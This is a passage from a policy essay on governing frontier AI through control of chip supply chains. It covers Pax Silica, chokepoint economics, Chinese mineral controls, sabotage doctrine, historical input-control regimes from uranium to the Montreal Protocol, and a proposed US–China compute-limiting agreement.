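The nearest thing to a standing coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The EU joined on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

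The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits members to very little. It uses the verbs "seek", "encourage" and "intend" to describe cooperation on investment, minerals, chips, energy and data centres, and efforts to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers. Members also recognise the importance of keeping sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control." No clause obliges a member to refuse a sale or to compensate another member for refusing one. The closest the text comes to conditional access is where members promise to try to give "trusted partners" the full range of AI technology, but it doesn't define "trusted".

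Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Three of the six countries that today's chip production requires, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, did not sign, although Taiwan and the EU belong to the wider grouping.

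Pax Silica doesn't have much money behind it yet. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for it, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that any had been spent. A second project, worth up to $50 million, would verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama. Bean thinks this kind of tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. He also reports that critics consider the grouping non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States.

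On AI safety, the founding declaration says only that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity. It doesn't mention dangerous capabilities, tests before release or national regulators. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 economies signed in June 2026, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to growth over strict rules. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said the United States believes in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and would resist burdensome regulation from abroad, according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

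Pax Silica therefore includes many of the right countries, but its policy is almost the opposite of the one the argument needs. Its members could add safety conditions later, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers already see it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. However, governments that joined to escape strict rules might leave if the club began to impose them.

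Beijing has already responded as if the controlling countries were a club. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicts that their companies will lose markets if China is excluded.

### The compute coalition

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published in June, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose that a group of democracies build data centres together. The group would be a loose network with no formal structure, and its members would not have to agree on every part of AI policy. They consider Pax Silica a good first step but worry that its plans for data centres rely too much on the Gulf states.

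Their plan relies on making membership profitable. The United States lacks the electricity and public support to host all the data centres it wants, and its allies lack computing power. The plan draws on a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre, in which each year of delay costs the owner about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of about $10 billion. A typical project takes 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. Governments could therefore offer one another's companies quick permits and grid connections, which would be valuable to the companies and require little public spending.

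Spreading data centres among allies would reduce the temptation to defect, because a country that hosts large American data centres has more to lose by quarrelling with Washington over sales to China. It would also make the coalition harder for outsiders to attack. But hosting gives a country power over the other members, which would make it harder for Washington to run the coalition alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts of computing power to the oil exporters of OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage share of world supply would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

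Unlike Pax Silica, the proposal includes joint AI safety research and common standards for transparency and incident reporting. It also argues that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure to cut corners. But it doesn't make access to chips conditional on another state's safety laws. It is mainly a plan for keeping a lead, with some cooperation on safety among the leaders.

### Why using a chokepoint drives others away

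Farrell and Newman argue in their 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence" that this kind of coercive power comes from control over the hubs of global networks. Newcomers tend to connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, because that is the most useful one to join, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions able to use that authority. It can then cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

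The chip industry became concentrated for somewhat different reasons. TSMC and ASML owe their positions more to experience and very high fixed costs than to the number of firms connected to them. But the political result is similar, because American law reaches both companies.

Farrell and Newman also expect states that fear such treatment to leave the network, build another or look for chokepoints of their own. Suppose losing access to a hub would cost a country 100 in the year it happens, and maintaining an inferior substitute costs 20 a year. Relying on the hub is cheaper as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 20 per cent. Every time the controlling state uses its power, other countries raise their estimate of that chance, including those that were never the target.

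Allies can respond this way too. After the United States tightened its controls on satellite parts around 1999, European manufacturers began advertising satellites without American components. The MATCH Act would make it much harder for toolmakers to avoid American controls this way. Its definition covers foreign machines with any controlled American content, and even those containing chips presumably made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. A toolmaker could avoid the controls only by using chips made without American technology, and China is the country trying hardest to build an industry that can make them.

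### China's minerals

In the invented example, the supplier gave up 10 to gain 12 by refusing an order that no competitor could take. If the rival can retaliate and make the supplier lose another 5, refusing means giving up 15 to gain 12, so the supplier sells.

China can impose such costs because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and many other components, and produces nearly all primary gallium. It has expanded its controls step by step:

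- In August 2023 it began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, both of which chipmakers use.
- In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers outside China had to stop production lines within weeks.
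- In October 2025 it added five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

The last measure closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and it won a concession. Ten days before it, the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The United States suspended that extension for a year after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October. China suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026 and its ban on the three metals until 27 November. Its licensing systems of 2023 and April 2025 stayed in force, so Chinese officials can still delay shipments by holding up licence applications, whether or not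 China renews the two suspensions.

China can also retaliate against a single member of a coalition. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Guangdong. The chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers could not build cars without them, and some cut production. The Dutch suspended their order in November. No other member of a chip coalition had promised to share the losses, and a coalition would need such a promise to withstand this tactic.

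The mineral chokepoint will probably not last as long as the one in EUV lithography. Other countries have the ore and know how to refine it, and they stopped refining it mainly because China did it more cheaply and tolerated the pollution. After a dispute with China in 2010 interrupted its supply, Japan invested in an Australian producer, and within about a decade it cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90 per cent to 60 per cent. Because diversifying is this slow, both sides can hurt each other in a contest over the next few years, so a coalition should expect to bargain over its controls.

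### Taiwan

China's most dangerous retaliation would be against Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI processors. Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy and holds only enough liquefied natural gas for about two weeks, so China could force factories to ration power without invading, through a blockade or even ship inspections. China's armed forces have repeatedly rehearsed a blockade since 2022.

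A blockade would stop the coalition from delivering chips to the countries that had accepted its safety rules, so the coalition could no longer reward them.

Some critics of export controls add that the controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely, because China would lose less from a shutdown of TSMC's factories if it already couldn't buy their best chips. The effect is real but probably modest. China still imports large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips, and a war or long blockade would harm China much more, through lost trade, sanctions and military risk, than any chip policy could. China also claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed.

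One precaution is to build factories outside Taiwan, and TSMC is doing so in Arizona, Japan and Germany. But Taiwanese leaders have long seen the world's dependence on their chips as a form of protection. If the coalition moved production away faster, it would be less exposed, but it would be asking Taiwan, a member it can't do without, to give up some of its security.

### Sabotage

A rival that can neither buy nor make enough chips could try to stop the leader from using its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers are already close to this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that if one state is about to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), its rivals face disaster whether that state loses control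 of the system or uses it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project, first through covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would dare make an open bid for a monopoly.

To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, place data centres far from cities and make these centres more transparent to other states. They also recommend controls to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

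In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf then rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but they happened during a war, so we can infer little from them about whether a state would start a war to stop a training run.

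A state relying on sabotage might strike too late or for no reason, because a forbidden training run isn't unmistakable the way a nuclear attack is. A satellite can't tell such a run from a data center's ordinary work for customers, and if most progress came from better algorithms, there might be no large new cluster to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

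Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can resume elsewhere from the last good copy. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within roughly a year. Destroying data centres would do more lasting damage, but bombing American or Chinese territory could lead to nuclear war, and the threat would not deter a leader who doubts that a rival would take that risk.

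The threat could still matter if each side thought there was even a modest chance that the other would act. A major power could then reject the coalition's safety rules and still make it dangerous for the coalition to pull far ahead. It might demand inspections of American laboratories in return for leaving them alone, which would be the first outside pressure on the United States to obey its own rules. Small excluded states could not credibly make such a threat.

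## What did earlier attempts to govern a technology through its inputs achieve?

Governments have tried several times to control a technology by controlling the inputs needed to make it. In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's uranium, and during the Cold War the Western allies kept advanced machinery from the Soviet bloc. Neither effort gave its main target a way to earn access. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offered benefits to countries that accepted their rules, and almost every country joined them.

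### Buying up the world's uranium

An atomic bomb needs uranium, or plutonium made from it, and in 1944 the richest known uranium ore came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo. That June the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, which reactors can turn into another bomb material. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, chaired the trust. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents for ore deposits in more than fifty countries. To hide the cost from Congress, the project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

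The owners of the ore could bargain too. In *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*, Spaak (1944) set out Belgium's terms. The Trust would get about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide under a contract, and the two governments would have first refusal on the Congo's ore until ten years after the contract ended. In return, Belgium would share in any commercial energy they produced from the ore.

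The Soviet Union, by contrast, had no way to qualify for ore. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that officials reaffirmed their aim of exclusive control over every deposit, at least until a wider arrangement became possible.

In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium then being mined. But a country that ignored costs could also work large deposits of poor ore, and the Trust's countries held only 35 per cent of those. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible, but the committee heard that only a revolution in extraction would make the poor ore usable. The 97 per cent figure covered uranium that mines could sell at a price ordinary buyers would pay, but Stalin was willing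 to spend far more and to sacrifice prisoners' lives to get it.

American forecasts mostly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. The historian Michael Gordin collects them in *How Long Until Armageddon?* In October 1945 General Leslie Groves told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. A month later he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

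Soviet scientists had been short of uranium. Their main atomic laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945, according to Oleynikov (2000) in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*. Search teams then found about 300 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, including more than 100 tons in barrels at a tannery. That was enough for the first research reactor, which took 46 tons, and the first load of the reactor that made plutonium for bombs, which took 150. More ore came from Czechoslovakia and East Germany, while the secret police put prisoners to work in the Soviet Union's own poor mines, as Mellor (2021) describes in *Soviet uranium boosters*. Prospectors also discovered that uranium is fairly common. Hardly anyone had looked for it before the war, because it was mainly used as a yellow pigment.

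The monopoly did cause some delay. Gordin judges that the uranium shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project, and its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, believed the German uranium saved a year. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in about 1950 without it, still well before the date the CIA considered most likely. Groves knew more about the shortage than almost anyone, but his forecasts were among the furthest off. He had estimated what the ruined Soviet economy could do in normal circumstances and did not allow for how much Stalin would sacrifice to get a bomb. Anyone forecasting when China will make its own EUV machines also has to guess how much its government will sacrifice.

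### CoCom and its successor

In January 1950 the United States and its allies began to coordinate their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris. It eventually had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members kept three lists, for nuclear goods, weapons, and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the consent of all the others. The United States used this veto most often, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*.

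CoCom had no treaty behind it, and *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) calls it a "gentlemen's agreement" that members could legally ignore. At first the United States could enforce it with a 1951 law that cut off American aid to any country that let strategic goods through, but that threat weakened as Europe and Japan grew rich. The lists of controlled goods also grew. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) argues that longer lists are harder to enforce and encourage suppliers to defect, and that American chip controls are already growing in the same way.

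In the best-known breach of CoCom's controls, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold Soviet buyers four milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. CoCom banned the sale of machines that could cut along three or more axes, so the companies told their governments that this was a two-axis model for a civilian plant. Four more machines followed in 1983, disguised as drilling machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that, by one account, the sales came to light only because an employee of a trading company in the deal informed CoCom.

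Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very useful. The Soviet navy had also begun launching quieter submarines before the machines arrived. As punishment, Japan barred the subsidiary from exporting to communist countries for a year. Norwegian police then discovered that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. In a September 1987 statement, the White House blamed weak national export controls more than the two companies (Reagan Library, 1987).

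Historians disagree about whether CoCom worked. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) cites a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom in effect "worked". Lind and Mastanduno argue, however, that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, through smuggling, spies and third countries, and fell behind for other reasons.

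Soviet industry was bad at using what it bought. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle and 85 per cent of design offices still copying drawings by hand, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. This weakens CoCom as a precedent for chip controls. If the planned economy caused much of the Soviet lag, similar controls will achieve less against China, whose companies have been very good at absorbing foreign technology.

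CoCom ended in March 1994, after the Soviet threat that had held it together disappeared. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia. Members cannot veto each other's sales. If a member approves a sale much like one that another member has refused in the past three years, it only has to report the approval within 60 days. This soon affected machine tool exports. *Wassenaar Failure*, an article in the trade magazine American Machinist, reports that in the mid to late 1990s Washington refused nearly half of all licence applications for sales to Chinese buyers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs.

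However, all members must still agree to any change to Wassenaar's control lists. According to the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Russia has used this rule to block new entries since it invaded Ukraine, and a growing number of states and the EU have adopted the blocked controls on their own. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes these moves as an early step towards a new group, possibly without Russia.

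Yet Wassenaar also provides a small example of the bargain a chip coalition would need. To join, a country needed adequate export controls, membership in the main non-proliferation agreements and a responsible policy towards states such as Iran. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes access to Western technology as a strong incentive to apply, and notes that Bulgaria lobbied hard after the members first refused it. Russia's case shows that this leverage can weaken once a country has been admitted. The United States accepted Russia in June 1995, when Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, but Russia withdrew the promise in 2000, when its membership was secure.

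### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, combined restrictions with rewards. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they could share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

Nuclear suppliers tightened their export terms after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common rules in 1978. Since 1992 the group has generally required a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons to open all its nuclear activities to inspection, including those that use no imported goods. This is the closest precedent for the argument that chip suppliers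 could set rules for AI, because a small group of suppliers set a condition on a whole national industry without negotiating it with the buyers. But in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its weapons.

Overall, nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963. He thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Supply controls are only part of the reason. Japan has enrichment plants and tons of plutonium and could build a bomb, but it relies on American protection instead. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) emphasises such security guarantees, which reassure countries that would otherwise feel threatened by staying unarmed.

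In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and to reconsider its wider relationship with Seoul. South Korea, which depended on the United States for both its electricity programme and its defence, cancelled the purchase. Pakistan had no comparable security guarantee against India. When France backed out of a similar sale, Pakistan used centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands and parts bought through front companies, and it tested bombs in 1998. A chip coalition could offer security guarantees to its allies, but hardly to China, whose main security worry is the coalition's leading member, the United States.

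Trager mentions critics who argue that civilian nuclear help also led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. Engineers learn from working on reactors, and some of that knowledge is useful for bombs. The problem is worse with chips, because a data centre that complies with the rules could later break them using the same hardware.

The nuclear powers never accepted the inspections they asked of others. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency's model applies largely to regional powers, and doubt that great powers would let inspectors into AI projects with uses in cyberwarfare. Inspectors can count warheads without making them less destructive, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows how it works. Trager writes that some powerful states accepted the treaties against biological and chemical weapons because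 they had other weapons they considered more effective.

### Access to a market as the reward

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used to cool refrigerators, make plastic foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs also destroyed the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol could take effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Its members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs and later agreed to stop using them.

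From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the same rules. Taiwan, which could not join a United Nations treaty, adopted the controls largely to protect its exports.

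Developing countries also got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. Rich members promised $160 million over three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally covered.

Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the money, because they arrived almost together. Conditions also favored both measures. DuPont, the American company that produced the most CFCs, backed international controls in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. In the terms used earlier for chips, countries lost little by complying and would have lost a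 good deal by staying out.

Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down.

The United States has spread aviation safety standards in a similar way. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration has checked whether foreign regulators meet the standards of the UN's aviation agency. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under American flight numbers. Mexico failed in 2021, changed its aviation law in 2023 and regained its rating that September. Like the certification plan for civilian AI described earlier, the programme assesses governments and leaves them to supervise their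 own companies. Mexico's case shows that a country will amend its laws to regain access to something valuable. But the United States was enforcing standards that Mexico had already accepted by treaty, and no government expects to gain a military advantage from unsafe airliners.

### How far do chips resemble these inputs?

| Input | Substitutes | Civilian value | Visibility | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
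| Uranium, 1940s | Poor ore, at a high cost | Very low | Low inside a closed country | New deposits found within a few years |
| Machinery under CoCom | Similar machines from careless members | High, but little trade between the blocs | Low after delivery | Fast in electronics |
| Nuclear material under the treaty | None for a bomb | Moderate, mainly electricity | High where inspectors have access | Slow |
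| CFCs | Available within years | High, but replaceable | High, through air samples | Slow |
| AI chips, 2026 | Weaker Chinese chips; better algorithms | Very high | High for large data centres, low for what they compute | Very fast |

Chips give a coalition more control over supply than uranium gave Groves. The Soviet Union could find more ore by sending out geologists, but China has to copy EUV machines. The Soviet shipyard could use its milling machines for many years, whereas chip buyers have to keep buying more, much as an airline keeps needing access to airports. Each purchase gives the coalition another chance to check whether the buyer is following the rules.

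Because chips are valuable to civilians, access to them is a far better reward than access to reactors, but more people also oppose withholding them. CoCom's members sold little to the Soviet bloc and could give up much of that trade, whereas the companies that make chipmaking tools today depend heavily on Chinese customers. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that ordinary people use AI every day on ordinary devices, while only specialists handle nuclear materials.

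Compute differs from nuclear material most in how quickly the amount needed falls. For decades the International Atomic Energy Agency has treated about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly what a bomb requires. If that amount fell tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it would be 25 grams after three years, and no inspectorate could rely on rules written for 25 kilograms. A forbidden training run is also harder to detect, because it leaves no trace like the CFCs that hidden factories released into the air.

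The precedents also differ from AI limits in what the leading states had to give up. The United States could accept limits on CFCs because its companies had substitutes to sell, and it accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty let it keep its nuclear weapons. Limits on frontier AI would give the leading states neither a substitute nor an exemption.

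## Which states would have to be in the group?

Whether the leading states would have to limit their own AI depends on who founds the coalition. The United States and its allies could start one without China, or the United States and China could start one together. Middle powers, which have some influence in AI or chipmaking but far less than those two, could also try to start one without either.

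| Founders | States they could bind | States they could not bind | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | Most chip importers, such as Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states | China, and the United States unless it chooses to obey | Moderate: tracking chips and auditing foreign regulators |
| The United States and China | Nearly everyone else, and each other while both agree | Either founder, once it decides to leave | Very heavy: inspectors in both countries' data centres, and checks on researchers |
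| Middle powers | Their own developers, and foreign firms selling in their markets | The United States and China, unless chip suppliers refuse to sell to them | Light among themselves, very heavy if they wanted to check the two largest powers |

### The United States and its allies

Most of the designs compared earlier start with this membership, and the group's rules would mainly apply to smaller states that import chips. Emery‑Xu and colleagues explain why small states often accept such rules. A small state that acquires a powerful weapon tends to frighten its neighbours into acquiring one too, which leaves it no safer, so it may do better to rely on a great power's protection. Cheating by a small state also does less harm to the others, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first.

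Neither reason applies to China. No country could credibly protect it from the United States, and if it secretly broke the rules, it could greatly change the balance of power. It also has its own chip industry to fall back on. A coalition of American allies could therefore bind Malaysia but not China, even if every supplier cooperated.

How much that matters depends on whether building frontier AI stays dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that each state building it has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The combined yearly risk would be about 18 per cent with ten such states and about 4 per cent with two. If developers learned how to build safe systems after five years, and then had no reason to build any other kind, limiting the technology to two states would cut the total risk over those years from 64 per cent to 18 per cent. But if the yearly risk never fell,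 the total risk from two states would reach 55 per cent after twenty years.

Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, an extra nuclear warhead was worth little, and they could agree to reduce their arsenals. Nobody knows whether extra AI capability will lose its value in the same way. If it keeps its value, the coalition needs rules that bind the great powers too.

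### Have great powers ever accepted such limits?

Emery‑Xu and his co-authors examined arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Two treaties from 1972 at first appear to be exceptions.

The major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. These weapons were of limited use to them, because germs can spread back to the attacker's own side and the nuclear weapons they already had were a better deterrent. Emery‑Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The convention has no inspections, because its members didn't think inspections would work and didn't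 consider a violation a critical threat.

The Soviet Union then built a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the weapons had little military value, since Moscow evidently thought they were worth the expense. But it makes the convention an even worse precedent for AI, because a great power cheated on an unverified ban even though it had a substitute for the weapons it was giving up.

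The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles to two sites in each country, and later to one. Emery‑Xu and his co-authors argue that the superpowers gave up little by accepting these limits, because the defences of the time would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after missile defence had begun to look workable.

Missile defence is a better precedent than they allow, though. The treaty lasted thirty years, and it also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space. But that limit came under pressure as soon as one side hoped the technology might work. In 1985, two years after President Reagan announced a programme of space-based defences, his administration reinterpreted the ban to permit much more testing.

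The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case for their finding. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the size and number of their battleships, then the strongest weapons at sea, and scrapped dozens of large warships. Cruisers, submarines and aircraft could only partly replace battleships. But the treaty limited a technology that all five navies already had, and battleships are hard to hide. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

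The finding therefore looks sound, although it depends on a small number of cases, and historians can judge whether a weapon had a substitute more easily than the leaders who gave it up. The biological example also suggests that AI might be different, because governments were more willing to give up a weapon that could harm its owner. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably escape its maker's control, each would have a reason to hold back whatever their rivals did. They would have to be fairly sure, because a leader who thought the first superintelligence might well obey its owner would fear coming second.

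### The United States and China together

If the coalition included China, other countries would lose their main ways of avoiding its rules. A country that lost access to American chips could not buy Huawei's instead, and Chinese companies could no longer supply it with ever stronger open-weight models. The United States and China also have most of the world's AI compute.

The most detailed plan for such a coalition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, drafted in November 2025. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

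The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could make new decisions only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement from day to day. The agreement's rules for AI training would depend on the number of operations a training run uses.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
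| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. But if methods improve tenfold a year, then a year after the drafters set the limit, a run at the limit would match one that had needed 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times what DeepSeek-R1 took. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, on training across scattered sites and on faster AI chips. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence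 work and whistleblowers.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Members would have 120 days to find and move their chips. The limit is 16 because that many H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster could also have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, so a cluster of that size could hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters during training.

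Such a low limit would be hard to enforce. The drafters expect intelligence services to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Police could trace a company's small clusters through sales records and interviews with technicians, but these methods would work much less well against a government that is hiding its own chips. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, if their operator found a way to train one model across them efficiently.

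Open withdrawal is a bigger danger, because the agreement would keep large data centres so that people could continue using existing AI. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Inspectors could lengthen these times by limiting the connections between chips, since running a model requires much less data to move between chips than training one does. The drafters considered destroying the chips, which might force a country that withdrew to spend a decade rebuilding, but decided that this was not clearly worth the lost benefits.

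States outside the agreement would lose their supply of AI chips, and members would also need authorisation to sell them any chip of the 28-nanometre generation or finer, which includes many chips in phones and cars. This is a far heavier penalty than losing frontier chips alone, and it would give even a country with no interest in AI a reason to join. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, at least at first. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project.

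Taiwan is a special problem because the chip supply depends on it, but China would not accept it as an equal party. The draft points to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

China and the United States would both have to give up something they value. China would have to let American inspectors watch its developers train models, although Chatham House doubts that it can accept outside access to confidential systems. The drafters would keep data inside the building and allow more automated checks at military sites. The United States would lose its technological lead, as the drafters acknowledge, and China would regain access to chips by joining. Emery‑Xu and colleagues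 warn that a bargain like this gets harder as one side pulls ahead, because the leader has more to give up.

The drafters also set a demanding test for verification. Members must be able to detect and stop a violation before it changes the balance of power. If the agreement collapses, no major power should be worse off than before it joined. A cap could make a collapse more dangerous by holding several countries close together just short of a breakthrough, so that each had more to gain from suddenly racing ahead. The drafters would reply that letting the race continue is more dangerous than that.

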